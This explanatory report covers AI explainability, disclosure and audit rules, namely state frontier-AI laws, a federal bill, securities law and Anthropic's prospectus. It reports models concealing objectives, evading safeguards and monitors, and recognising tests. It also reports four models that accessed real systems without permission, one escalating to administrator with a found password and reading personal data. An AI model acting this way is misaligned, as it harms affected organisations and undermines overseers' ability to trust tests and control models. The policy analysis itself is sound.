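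This is probably the strongest power in any of these laws to demand an explanation, but it belongs to a regulator, not to auditors or investors acting for themselves. It also does not require a company to have an explanation ready. A developer that receives such an order can hand over its documents, tests and internal research, but not a full explanation of the model, because its own scientists do not have one.

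### Three similar state laws

In the US, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers that share "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) also finds the three laws very similar, except that Illinois requires an audit. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

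| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; some duties from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

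The main document is a frontier AI framework, in which the developer describes how it identifies, measures and reduces catastrophic risk. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

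The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. Its framework must describe how it tests for those abilities, when it involves outsiders, how it protects unreleased model parameters from theft and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. In Illinois, the duty to publish the framework starts in 2028, although California already requires one from the same companies.

The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. All frontier developers must state basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Illinois wants these summaries to be machine-readable so they are easier to verify. A system card that contains the required information is enough, so the law makes part of a voluntary document compulsory.

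The developer does not have to explain why its model behaves as it does. Everyday harms, such as biased answers or bad financial advice, also fall outside these documents unless they could lead to a catastrophe. One definition, in Illinois, comes close to covering misalignment. A developer that discovers its model has deceived it to get around the developer's controls must report this if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

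The Illinois law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the state attorneys general can enforce the three laws. An investor who spots a false claim therefore cannot sue under them.

### The Illinois audit

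A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the company complied with the law's sections on its framework, transparency reports and public statements. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

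This audit checks compliance rather than safety. A developer whose framework promises three tests before each release could pass by running all three, reporting them honestly and acting on the results as promised, even if the tests were too easy. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. But the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, let alone whether anyone understands the model.

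The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company published. This gives the auditor a stronger position than METR had at OpenAI, where the investigators worked from a list of agreed questions. The law does not specifically mention queries, activations or fine-tuning, so an auditor who wants to rerun a safety test would have to argue that checking compliance requires it. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

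The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and explain the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed. It must also disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The company itself may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials can also request the report, but the law entitles them only to a version with these redactions. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees everything. Judging by METR's experience at Anthropic, investors should expect the public version to contain more conclusions than evidence.

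The law only partly secures the auditor's independence. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. However, the company still chooses the auditor it pays, which Brundage's proposed rule would forbid. The law also doesn't specify whether free use of a developer's models, which METR and AVERI accept, would count as a financial interest.

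Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has no established standards like those for auditing financial accounts. The delay until 2028 gives the profession some time to write them. Without them, one auditor might reread the company's documents while another repeats its tests, and both could report substantial compliance. Readers therefore need the methods section of an audit report to judge its conclusion.

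### A federal bill

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would go further. A group of representatives led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no later action by September, so no company has to comply with the bill.

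According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill divides developers of models above 10²⁶ operations into tiers:

| Tier | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Any | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also a framework, registration and a yearly compliance audit |
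| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The bill counts spending, so it would cover some companies that Illinois does not. A start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit under the bill but not in Illinois.

Unlike the compliance auditor, the verifier would judge whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier could see unredacted materials at any time. If it concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model.

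This covers the question that the Illinois audit leaves out, but a verifier may not be able to answer it. There is no agreed way to weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of disaster, and Cotra argued that companies' claims about losing control of AI are not yet precise enough to verify. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same records. The proposed licensing system and yearly reports by Congress's audit office on the verifiers' independence might expose careless work, but they would not settle such a disagreement.

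The bill would also bar states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says it targets the three state laws. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, the Illinois audit might never take place, but large developers would face a federal one. For now, developers should still prepare for the Illinois audit.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic covered roughly this subject.

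### Which rules require which kind of evidence

| Rule | Local explanation | Global explanation | Documents | Outside audit | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Main reasons for a refusal | No | Notice to the applicant | No | Now |
| US model-risk guidance | No | In effect, for internal reviewers | For bank examiners | No | Since April 2026 |
| Canada's E-23 | No | In effect, for internal reviewers | For the supervisor | No | From May 2027 |
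| EU data protection law | For solely automated decisions | No | Information for the person affected | No | Now |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Information that helps deployers explain outputs | Partly: general logic and performance | For authorities and deployers | No | From December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | System's role and main elements of the decision | No | No | No | Formally since August 2026, but see above |
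| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | No | For the AI Office, customers and the public | No | Since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | No | No | For the AI Office | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | For the public and the state | No | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | For the public and the state | No | From January 2027 |
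| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No | For the public and the state | Yearly | From January 2027; audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | For the public and the government | Yearly, plus continuous verification for the largest | Bill only |

The local explanations are all for people affected by a decision, and the frontier laws don't require any. Global explanations appear only in rules for narrower systems, such as credit models, for which a company can produce a global explanation.

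None of the twelve routinely requires a company to explain a model's internals, meaning what its activations represent or how they lead to an output. The EU comes closest by requiring technical documentation of a general-purpose model's architecture and number of parameters, but these details don't explain how the model reaches an answer. The AI Office could ask about internals when it orders an explanation, and an evaluator under the Code might negotiate access to them.

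Legislators were probably right not to demand a full explanation of a frontier model, because the available methods are so incomplete. They could still have required developers to report the internal evidence they already have. Anthropic chose to disclose its internal measurements of evaluation awareness for Mythos 5.2. The Illinois law requires a large developer to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carries out under its own framework. If the framework does not include such measurements, the developer can usually leave them out of its transparency report, unless the omission makes its statements about catastrophic risk misleading.

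## What can investors require?

State laws on frontier AI let developers omit most of their internal evidence about a model from public reports. US securities law can require more disclosure, because it covers facts that matter to the value of the shares. But it also stops a listed company from telling one shareholder what it withholds from the others. Investors who negotiate privately before investing can see much more.

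### What counts as material

Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important to an investment decision. The US Supreme Court set out this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), adding that a material fact must significantly change the "total mix" of available information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it told courts to judge uncertain events by weighing their probability against their size.

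Suppose a frontier developer is worth $500 billion, and there is a 2% chance that one of its models will cause an incident costing $100 billion. The expected loss from that incident is $2 billion, while the developer is almost certain to spend $50 million repairing a faulty product. The unlikely incident matters far more to a shareholder, although nobody can calculate the 2% with any confidence.

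An explanation of the model is material only if it could change an estimate like this one. An attribution graph for a rhyming couplet would not change the estimate, but evidence that the developer's main safety test no longer works because the model recognises it probably would.

A company may usually withhold a material fact unless a rule requires disclosure or its silence would make an earlier statement misleading. The rules are strictest for a prospectus, the document a company must give people when it offers them shares. The prospectus must describe the material risks, and buyers can sue if it omits a material fact that the rules require or whose omission makes it misleading. SEC rules do not specifically require an explanation of how a model works.

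The commentary site The State of AI argues that this system assumes the worst outcome is financial, whereas Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, has described outcomes in which investors would lose more than money. The objection is sound, because shareholders can't lose more on their shares than the shares are worth, so human extinction affects the valuation no more than an ordinary bankruptcy would. Disclosure that is adequate for investors may therefore be too little for everyone else.

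### Why shareholders cannot see what an auditor sees

Since 2000, the SEC's Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") has barred listed companies from giving material information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it, unless they also tell the public. A listed frontier developer would probably break this rule if it showed its ten largest shareholders the unpublished results of a test in which its new model evaded a monitor. If it showed the results to all its shareholders, competitors could see them too, since any competitor can buy a share.

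The regulation exempts people who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its accountants, and anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information secret. An auditor can therefore study a model's activations under a confidentiality agreement. A fund could sign one too, but insider-trading law would then generally stop it from trading the company's shares until the information became public or lost its importance, a restriction few funds would accept for long.

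Private deals work differently. Suppose a bank offers $200 million for the imaginary lender. Before it signs, its staff can rerun the lender's model on past applications with the postcodes switched, which would expose the postcode rule. The bank can then lower its offer or insist on a new model. It can also ask the sellers to guarantee that the model complies with lending law, and hold back $20 million of the price for two years in case the guarantee proves false.

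Investors in a frontier developer can ask for similar terms before it goes public, and a bank that lends to it can require prompt notice of serious incidents. Whether they get these terms depends on their bargaining power. A developer with more funding offers than it needs can turn away an investor who asks to fine-tune its model.

When a company goes public, the banks that sell its shares, called underwriters, come closest to inspecting it on the public's behalf. They can be liable for a misleading prospectus unless they conducted a reasonable investigation, so they have a reason to question the company's engineers and the standing to do so. They do not usually publish what they learn.

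### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that contains its prospectus, is dated 26 October. Its cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. Investors therefore have Anthropic's account of its models, backed by the threat of lawsuits.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, spent far fewer pages on its risks. But length is a poor measure of candour. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a wide range of risks before they go public.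 They have good reason to, because disclosing a risk makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they weren't warned.

Anthropic is unusually frank about how well it can test its models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's statement that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. Anthropic adds that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". This is probably the most important sentence in the filing for anyone hoping for an explanation, because a developer that warns its measurements may get worse cannot promise investors that its understanding will keep pace with its products.

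Anthropic gives similar warnings about control. Its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete" and people have already circumvented them, according to the passages in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills reports its warning that models may work faster than human reviewers can follow. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that a misaligned model could introduce flaws into the training of its successors, because the company's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research.

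Courts distinguish between warning that something could happen and disclosing that it already has. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet over filings that described a data-security failure as only a possibility, although Google had already discovered one. Anthropic avoids this mistake in at least one important case, disclosing that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That finding depends on Anthropic's ability to measure alignment, which the company expects may decline.

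Critics disagree about what is missing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as a routine problem. The filing's wording supports his reading, though his reading seems at odds with press coverage of the filing's extreme warnings. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company, so investors learn that people are worried but not what the company itself believes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more definite elsewhere, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, according to Nolan.

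Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic counts only the harms that might cost it money. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of human skills. Chakravorti wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would disclose who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti also runs the register of AI harms used to identify the filing's omissions, so the choice of omissions is not neutral. Still, the proposed questions would be useful to shareholders, because customers who learn how much it really costs to check a model's work may buy less of it.

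The public risk report that Anthropic issued in August gives investors a better argument about misalignment than a risk factor does. A risk factor only has to warn, whereas the report makes claims that a reader can dispute. For example, it concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic rates each of the four lines of evidence behind that conclusion more cautiously. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on either experience with earlier models or the alignment tests, and "somewhat unlikely" based on either experiments with deliberately harmful training or a review of the actual training process.

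Weak evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if the pieces are independent. Suppose an investor starts with even odds that the model is misaligned. Of the four lines of evidence, two each shift the odds by a factor of three in the model's favour, and two by a factor of two. Together they bring the odds to 36 to 1 against misalignment, or a probability of about 3%. If all four depended on the same tests, and the model could recognise those tests, the odds might be only 3 to 1 against, or 25%. An investor should therefore ask Anthropic how much the four lines have in common. These numbers are illustrative, but the question applies to any developer that reaches a confident verdict by combining several modest findings.

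The prospectus and the risk report would both be more useful with figures that let investors compare one year, or one company, with another.

| What Anthropic tells investors | Evidence that would help them judge it |
|---|---|
| People have circumvented its safeguards | Number of serious bypasses found, hours needed to find each one, and time taken to fix it |
| Its ability to measure alignment may decline | Results of the same tests on successive models, with and without signs that the model recognised the test |
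| Models do a growing share of its code and research | Share of important changes that a person reviewed, and share of planted faults that reviewers caught |
| Four models entered real systems without permission | Number of test runs searched, the search method, and whether an outsider repeated the search |

None of these figures requires a full explanation of the model, and only the second might need access to its activations. A company could publish all four without helping a rival much, though it might have to delay details of bypasses it has not yet fixed.

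Candour also carries legal risk. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A developer that measures and reports a problem gives claimants evidence, and it would have less to disclose if it had never looked. Investors would make this worse if they rewarded silence with a higher share price.

### False claims about AI

The SEC has mostly pursued companies whose AI barely existed or did not do what the companies claimed. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC charged Presto Automation, a listed company whose product took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed the product removed the need for staff to take orders, but people had to step in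 on most orders.

A few months later, US authorities accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors said that workers overseas completed them by hand and that the true rate of automation was effectively zero. The newsletter 7wData's total of $240 million for "AI washing" fraud is misleading because it combines this case with that of Ramil Palafox, which accounts for most of the money. In the Palafox case, the SEC alleged a cryptocurrency pyramid scheme that used AI trading as one of its selling points.

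Exposing these claims did not require an explanation of a model. An investor in Nate could have asked for the logs of 100 purchases and the payroll records of the people who handled them. 7wData similarly advises software buyers to ask vendors for logs and code samples that prove the AI does the work.

A statement such as "we understand how our models make decisions" is harder to challenge because it sounds like an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for an opinion in a registration statement if it does not sincerely hold that opinion, or if it omits facts about how it formed the opinion and the omission misleads a reasonable investor. A developer would therefore take a risk if it made such a statement without disclosing that its researchers had explained only a few selected outputs. None of the SEC cases described here tested a claim of this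 kind.

### The regulator's position and the AUDIT AI Act

In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, was sceptical of special rules for each new technology and thought the existing materiality-based rules could cover AI. The committee only advises the SEC, so its recommendation does not require companies to do anything.

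According to 7wData, the SEC's examination priorities for 2026 require claims about AI capabilities to match the systems and controls in place. The SEC uses these priorities to announce what its examiners will look at in firms such as investment advisers and brokers. They could matter to a fund manager that advertises an AI trading model, but they impose no new requirements on a frontier developer that sells shares.

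Four senators, two from each party, introduced the Advancing Uniform Disclosure of Investments and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence (AUDIT AI) Act on 19 November 2026. The bill is mainly about financing. *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the SEC would have 180 days to write the rules. Listed companies outside the financial sector would have to identify the joint ventures and separate entities through which they pay for AI infrastructure, along with related leases and guarantees. The SEC could also ask for debt levels and the names of major counterparties, according to *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (IANS, 2026).

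The rules would also cover corporate oversight and "AI-related risks", so the SEC might use them to ask how a board supervises its models. But the senators say they want to show investors where the money goes, how companies finance it and what risks follow. Citing the bill as a demand for explainable models would be a mistake, and nobody has to comply with it unless Congress passes it. The AI Bubble Transparency Act, a bill from June, has a similar focus. It would have a federal research office collect data on how exposed banks, insurers and funds are to companies that build AI infrastructure, according to AIMA's *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026).

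The emphasis on financing is understandable. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Before the filing, the analyst interviewed by Morningstar wanted to know how much of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under contract, how much was under construction, and what late delivery would cost. An accountant can answer such questions from contracts, but nobody can yet do the same for questions about a model's hidden goals.

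### Votes and funds

Shareholders can also propose resolutions, which are usually advisory. In December 2023, a proposal at Microsoft for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation received about 21% of the vote. Two months later, 37.5% of votes at Apple supported a union federation's request for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. A similar proposal at Netflix in 2024 received about 43%. None included a request for the company to explain how a model reaches its outputs. All three failed, though support of that size puts pressure on a board.

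At Anthropic, outside shareholders cannot win such a vote without the founders. According to its prospectus, a company controlled by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, and the shares held by most of the company's strategic business partners carry none. If the founders opposed a resolution calling for a safety audit and 60% of the remaining votes backed it, the official result would be about 30% in favor. Investors and the board should read the result as a share of the votes the founders do not control.

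The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, generally elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and are meant to have expertise in fields including AI safety, so they might be more open to an audit request than a profit-minded board. Mowshowitz is less hopeful. He calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

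Large funds have published general expectations. In 2023, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, asked companies for board accountability, transparency and explainability, and sound risk management. The British asset manager LGIM published similar expectations, and both backed the Apple resolution. Neither defines "explainability" in a way that an auditor could test, so a company could claim to meet the requirement with a model card, a page of feature scores or a description of its review process. A fund that wants to know whether the lender treats postcodes fairly should instead ask for approval rates by postcode and income.

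The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, goes into more detail in its 2025 report *Explainable AI in Finance*. The report considers which explanation methods meet the needs of different groups, such as regulators, risk managers, investment staff and clients, and calls for common standards for measuring the quality of explanations. It concerns financial firms that use AI to make loans or manage money. It would help a shareholder of the lender more than a shareholder of the frontier developer, whose model is much too large for most of the methods.

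### What the auditor of the accounts checks

A listed company's auditor gives an opinion only on the accounts and, at larger companies, the controls over financial reporting. A newly listed company usually doesn't need an opinion on those controls until its second annual report. The auditor also reads the rest of the annual report for statements that conflict with the accounts, but gives no opinion on it. The audit does not cover Anthropic's warnings about misaligned models or the claims in its risk report, though investors could easily assume that an auditor has checked a listed company's claims about AI.

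A dangerous model can still affect the accounts through the harm it causes. Under US accounting rules, a company records a loss from a legal claim once the loss is probable and the company can estimate the amount, and it describes the claim in the notes if a material loss is reasonably possible. After the four unauthorised intrusions, the auditor would want to know whether the affected organisations might sue and for how much. The reason the models behaved that way would matter to the auditor only if it changed the likelihood or size of those claims.

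The auditor has to look more closely when a model produces a figure in the accounts. Suppose the imaginary lender has 10,000 loans of $20,000 each. Its model predicts that 4% of borrowers will default, and the lender expects to lose 60% of the money on each defaulted loan. The allowance for bad loans is

$200 million × 4% × 60% = $4.8 million

If 6% of borrowers default, the lender will need $7.2 million, so it has overstated its yearly profit of $20 million by $2.4 million, or 12%. Auditors often start from a threshold of about 5% of profit, so they would almost certainly treat this as material.

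US auditing standards offer three ways to test an estimate like this. The auditor can examine how the company made it, produce an independent estimate for comparison, or wait for later events that reveal the right answer before signing the opinion. For a model, the first of these calls for several kinds of evidence:

- complete and accurate loan data, which the auditor can trace back to signed agreements and payments;
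- a comparison of earlier predictions with the defaults that followed;
- a record of which version of the model ran, who approved it and who changed it;
- a list of cases in which staff overrode the model, with their reasons;
- a test of how much the allowance moves when an assumption, such as the unemployment rate, changes.

The comparison with past defaults is the most informative. If the model predicted 400 defaults last year and 600 happened, chance is a very poor explanation, because random variation would normally change the total by only about 40 in either direction. A recession might explain the difference, since it makes many borrowers default at the same time. The auditor would then ask whether this year's estimate allows for another recession.

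A list of Shapley values would add little here, although an auditor might use one to spot an absurd input, such as the loan's reference number. The lender lacks repayment data on applicants it refused, which is a serious problem for anyone testing fairness but hardly matters to the allowance, because the allowance covers only loans the lender made.

A language model can also supply information for the company's accounts, for example by reading contracts and extracting the dates on which the company may record revenue. The auditor does not need to know how the model reads the contracts to test its accuracy. If the auditor checks 300 randomly chosen contracts and finds no mistakes, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A random sample could still miss a very large contract with unusual terms, so the auditor should check the largest ones separately. The company should keep each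 document, instruction, output and model version, because running the model again next year may give a different answer.

Financial auditors learned to distrust records that a company assembles after an event. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, applies this distrust to AI oversight, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The investigators at OpenAI had the same problem with transcripts that the company selected afterwards.

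### Should investors demand independent safety audits?

Since the accounts reveal so little about a model, shareholders might reasonably ask for a second audit that covers safety. Cost is not a serious objection, since even the highest of the proposed AI Assurance Levels would cost only several million dollars a year. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, and a $5 million audit would be 0.03% of that. Staff time, tighter security and the risk of leaks would probably be a greater burden than the fee.

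The company has to pay for an audit, because no single shareholder would. A fund that owned 1% of a developer and spent $5 million on an audit would receive 1% of the benefit, so it would break even only if the audit were worth $500 million to the company. If the company pays, shareholders share the cost in proportion to their holdings, and the audit only has to be worth what it costs. But the company would then also want to choose the auditor, which is why Miles Brundage proposed that companies pay for audits without choosing who does them.

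What shareholders would learn depends on the review's scope and redactions. They could learn that an independent team had confirmed the company's test results or found a safeguard much weaker than advertised. They would not get a guarantee that the model has no hidden goals. The company would probably cut much of the evidence from the public version, as Anthropic did with METR's review, and Regulation FD would normally prevent it from giving favoured investors a fuller one.

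A public audit may also do little for existing shareholders. Suppose a developer's shares trade at $100 and an audit reveals a serious fault. The price might fall to $80 within minutes, before an ordinary shareholder could react. Existing holders would bear the loss, although later buyers would avoid overpaying. The holders gain only if the company repairs the fault before it causes an incident that would have cost them more than $20 a share, or if the prospect of an audit makes the company more careful. A private buyer is in a better position because it receives the results before it commits any money.

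A fund that owns shares in most large companies has a further reason to care. If a model disabled banks or power grids, the fund would lose money on its banks and utilities as well as on the developer, and selling the developer's shares beforehand would not protect the rest. It should therefore be more interested in preventing the incident than in trading on the news. But its options are limited. It can vote against directors, refuse to buy new shares, or sue if the company made false statements. At Anthropic, the founders' special share weakens the fund's vote, and the trust elects most of the board without asking shareholders.

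Insurers and lenders may be able to do more with an audit, because they can tie contract terms to its results. An insurer could refuse cover until the developer fixed a fault, or charge more for each month of delay. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as Nolan reports, that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

Shareholders can still reasonably demand an audit if they ask for something the company can deliver. From 2028, they could ask the board to extend the yearly Illinois compliance audit to the safety claims its sales depend on, and to publish the methods, the access the auditor had, and a description of everything the company removed. The Partnership on AI's draft recommendations could help the board decide where to report the results. A resolution that called only for "an independent safety audit" would leave these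 details to the company, which could comply by hiring a friendly firm for two weeks.
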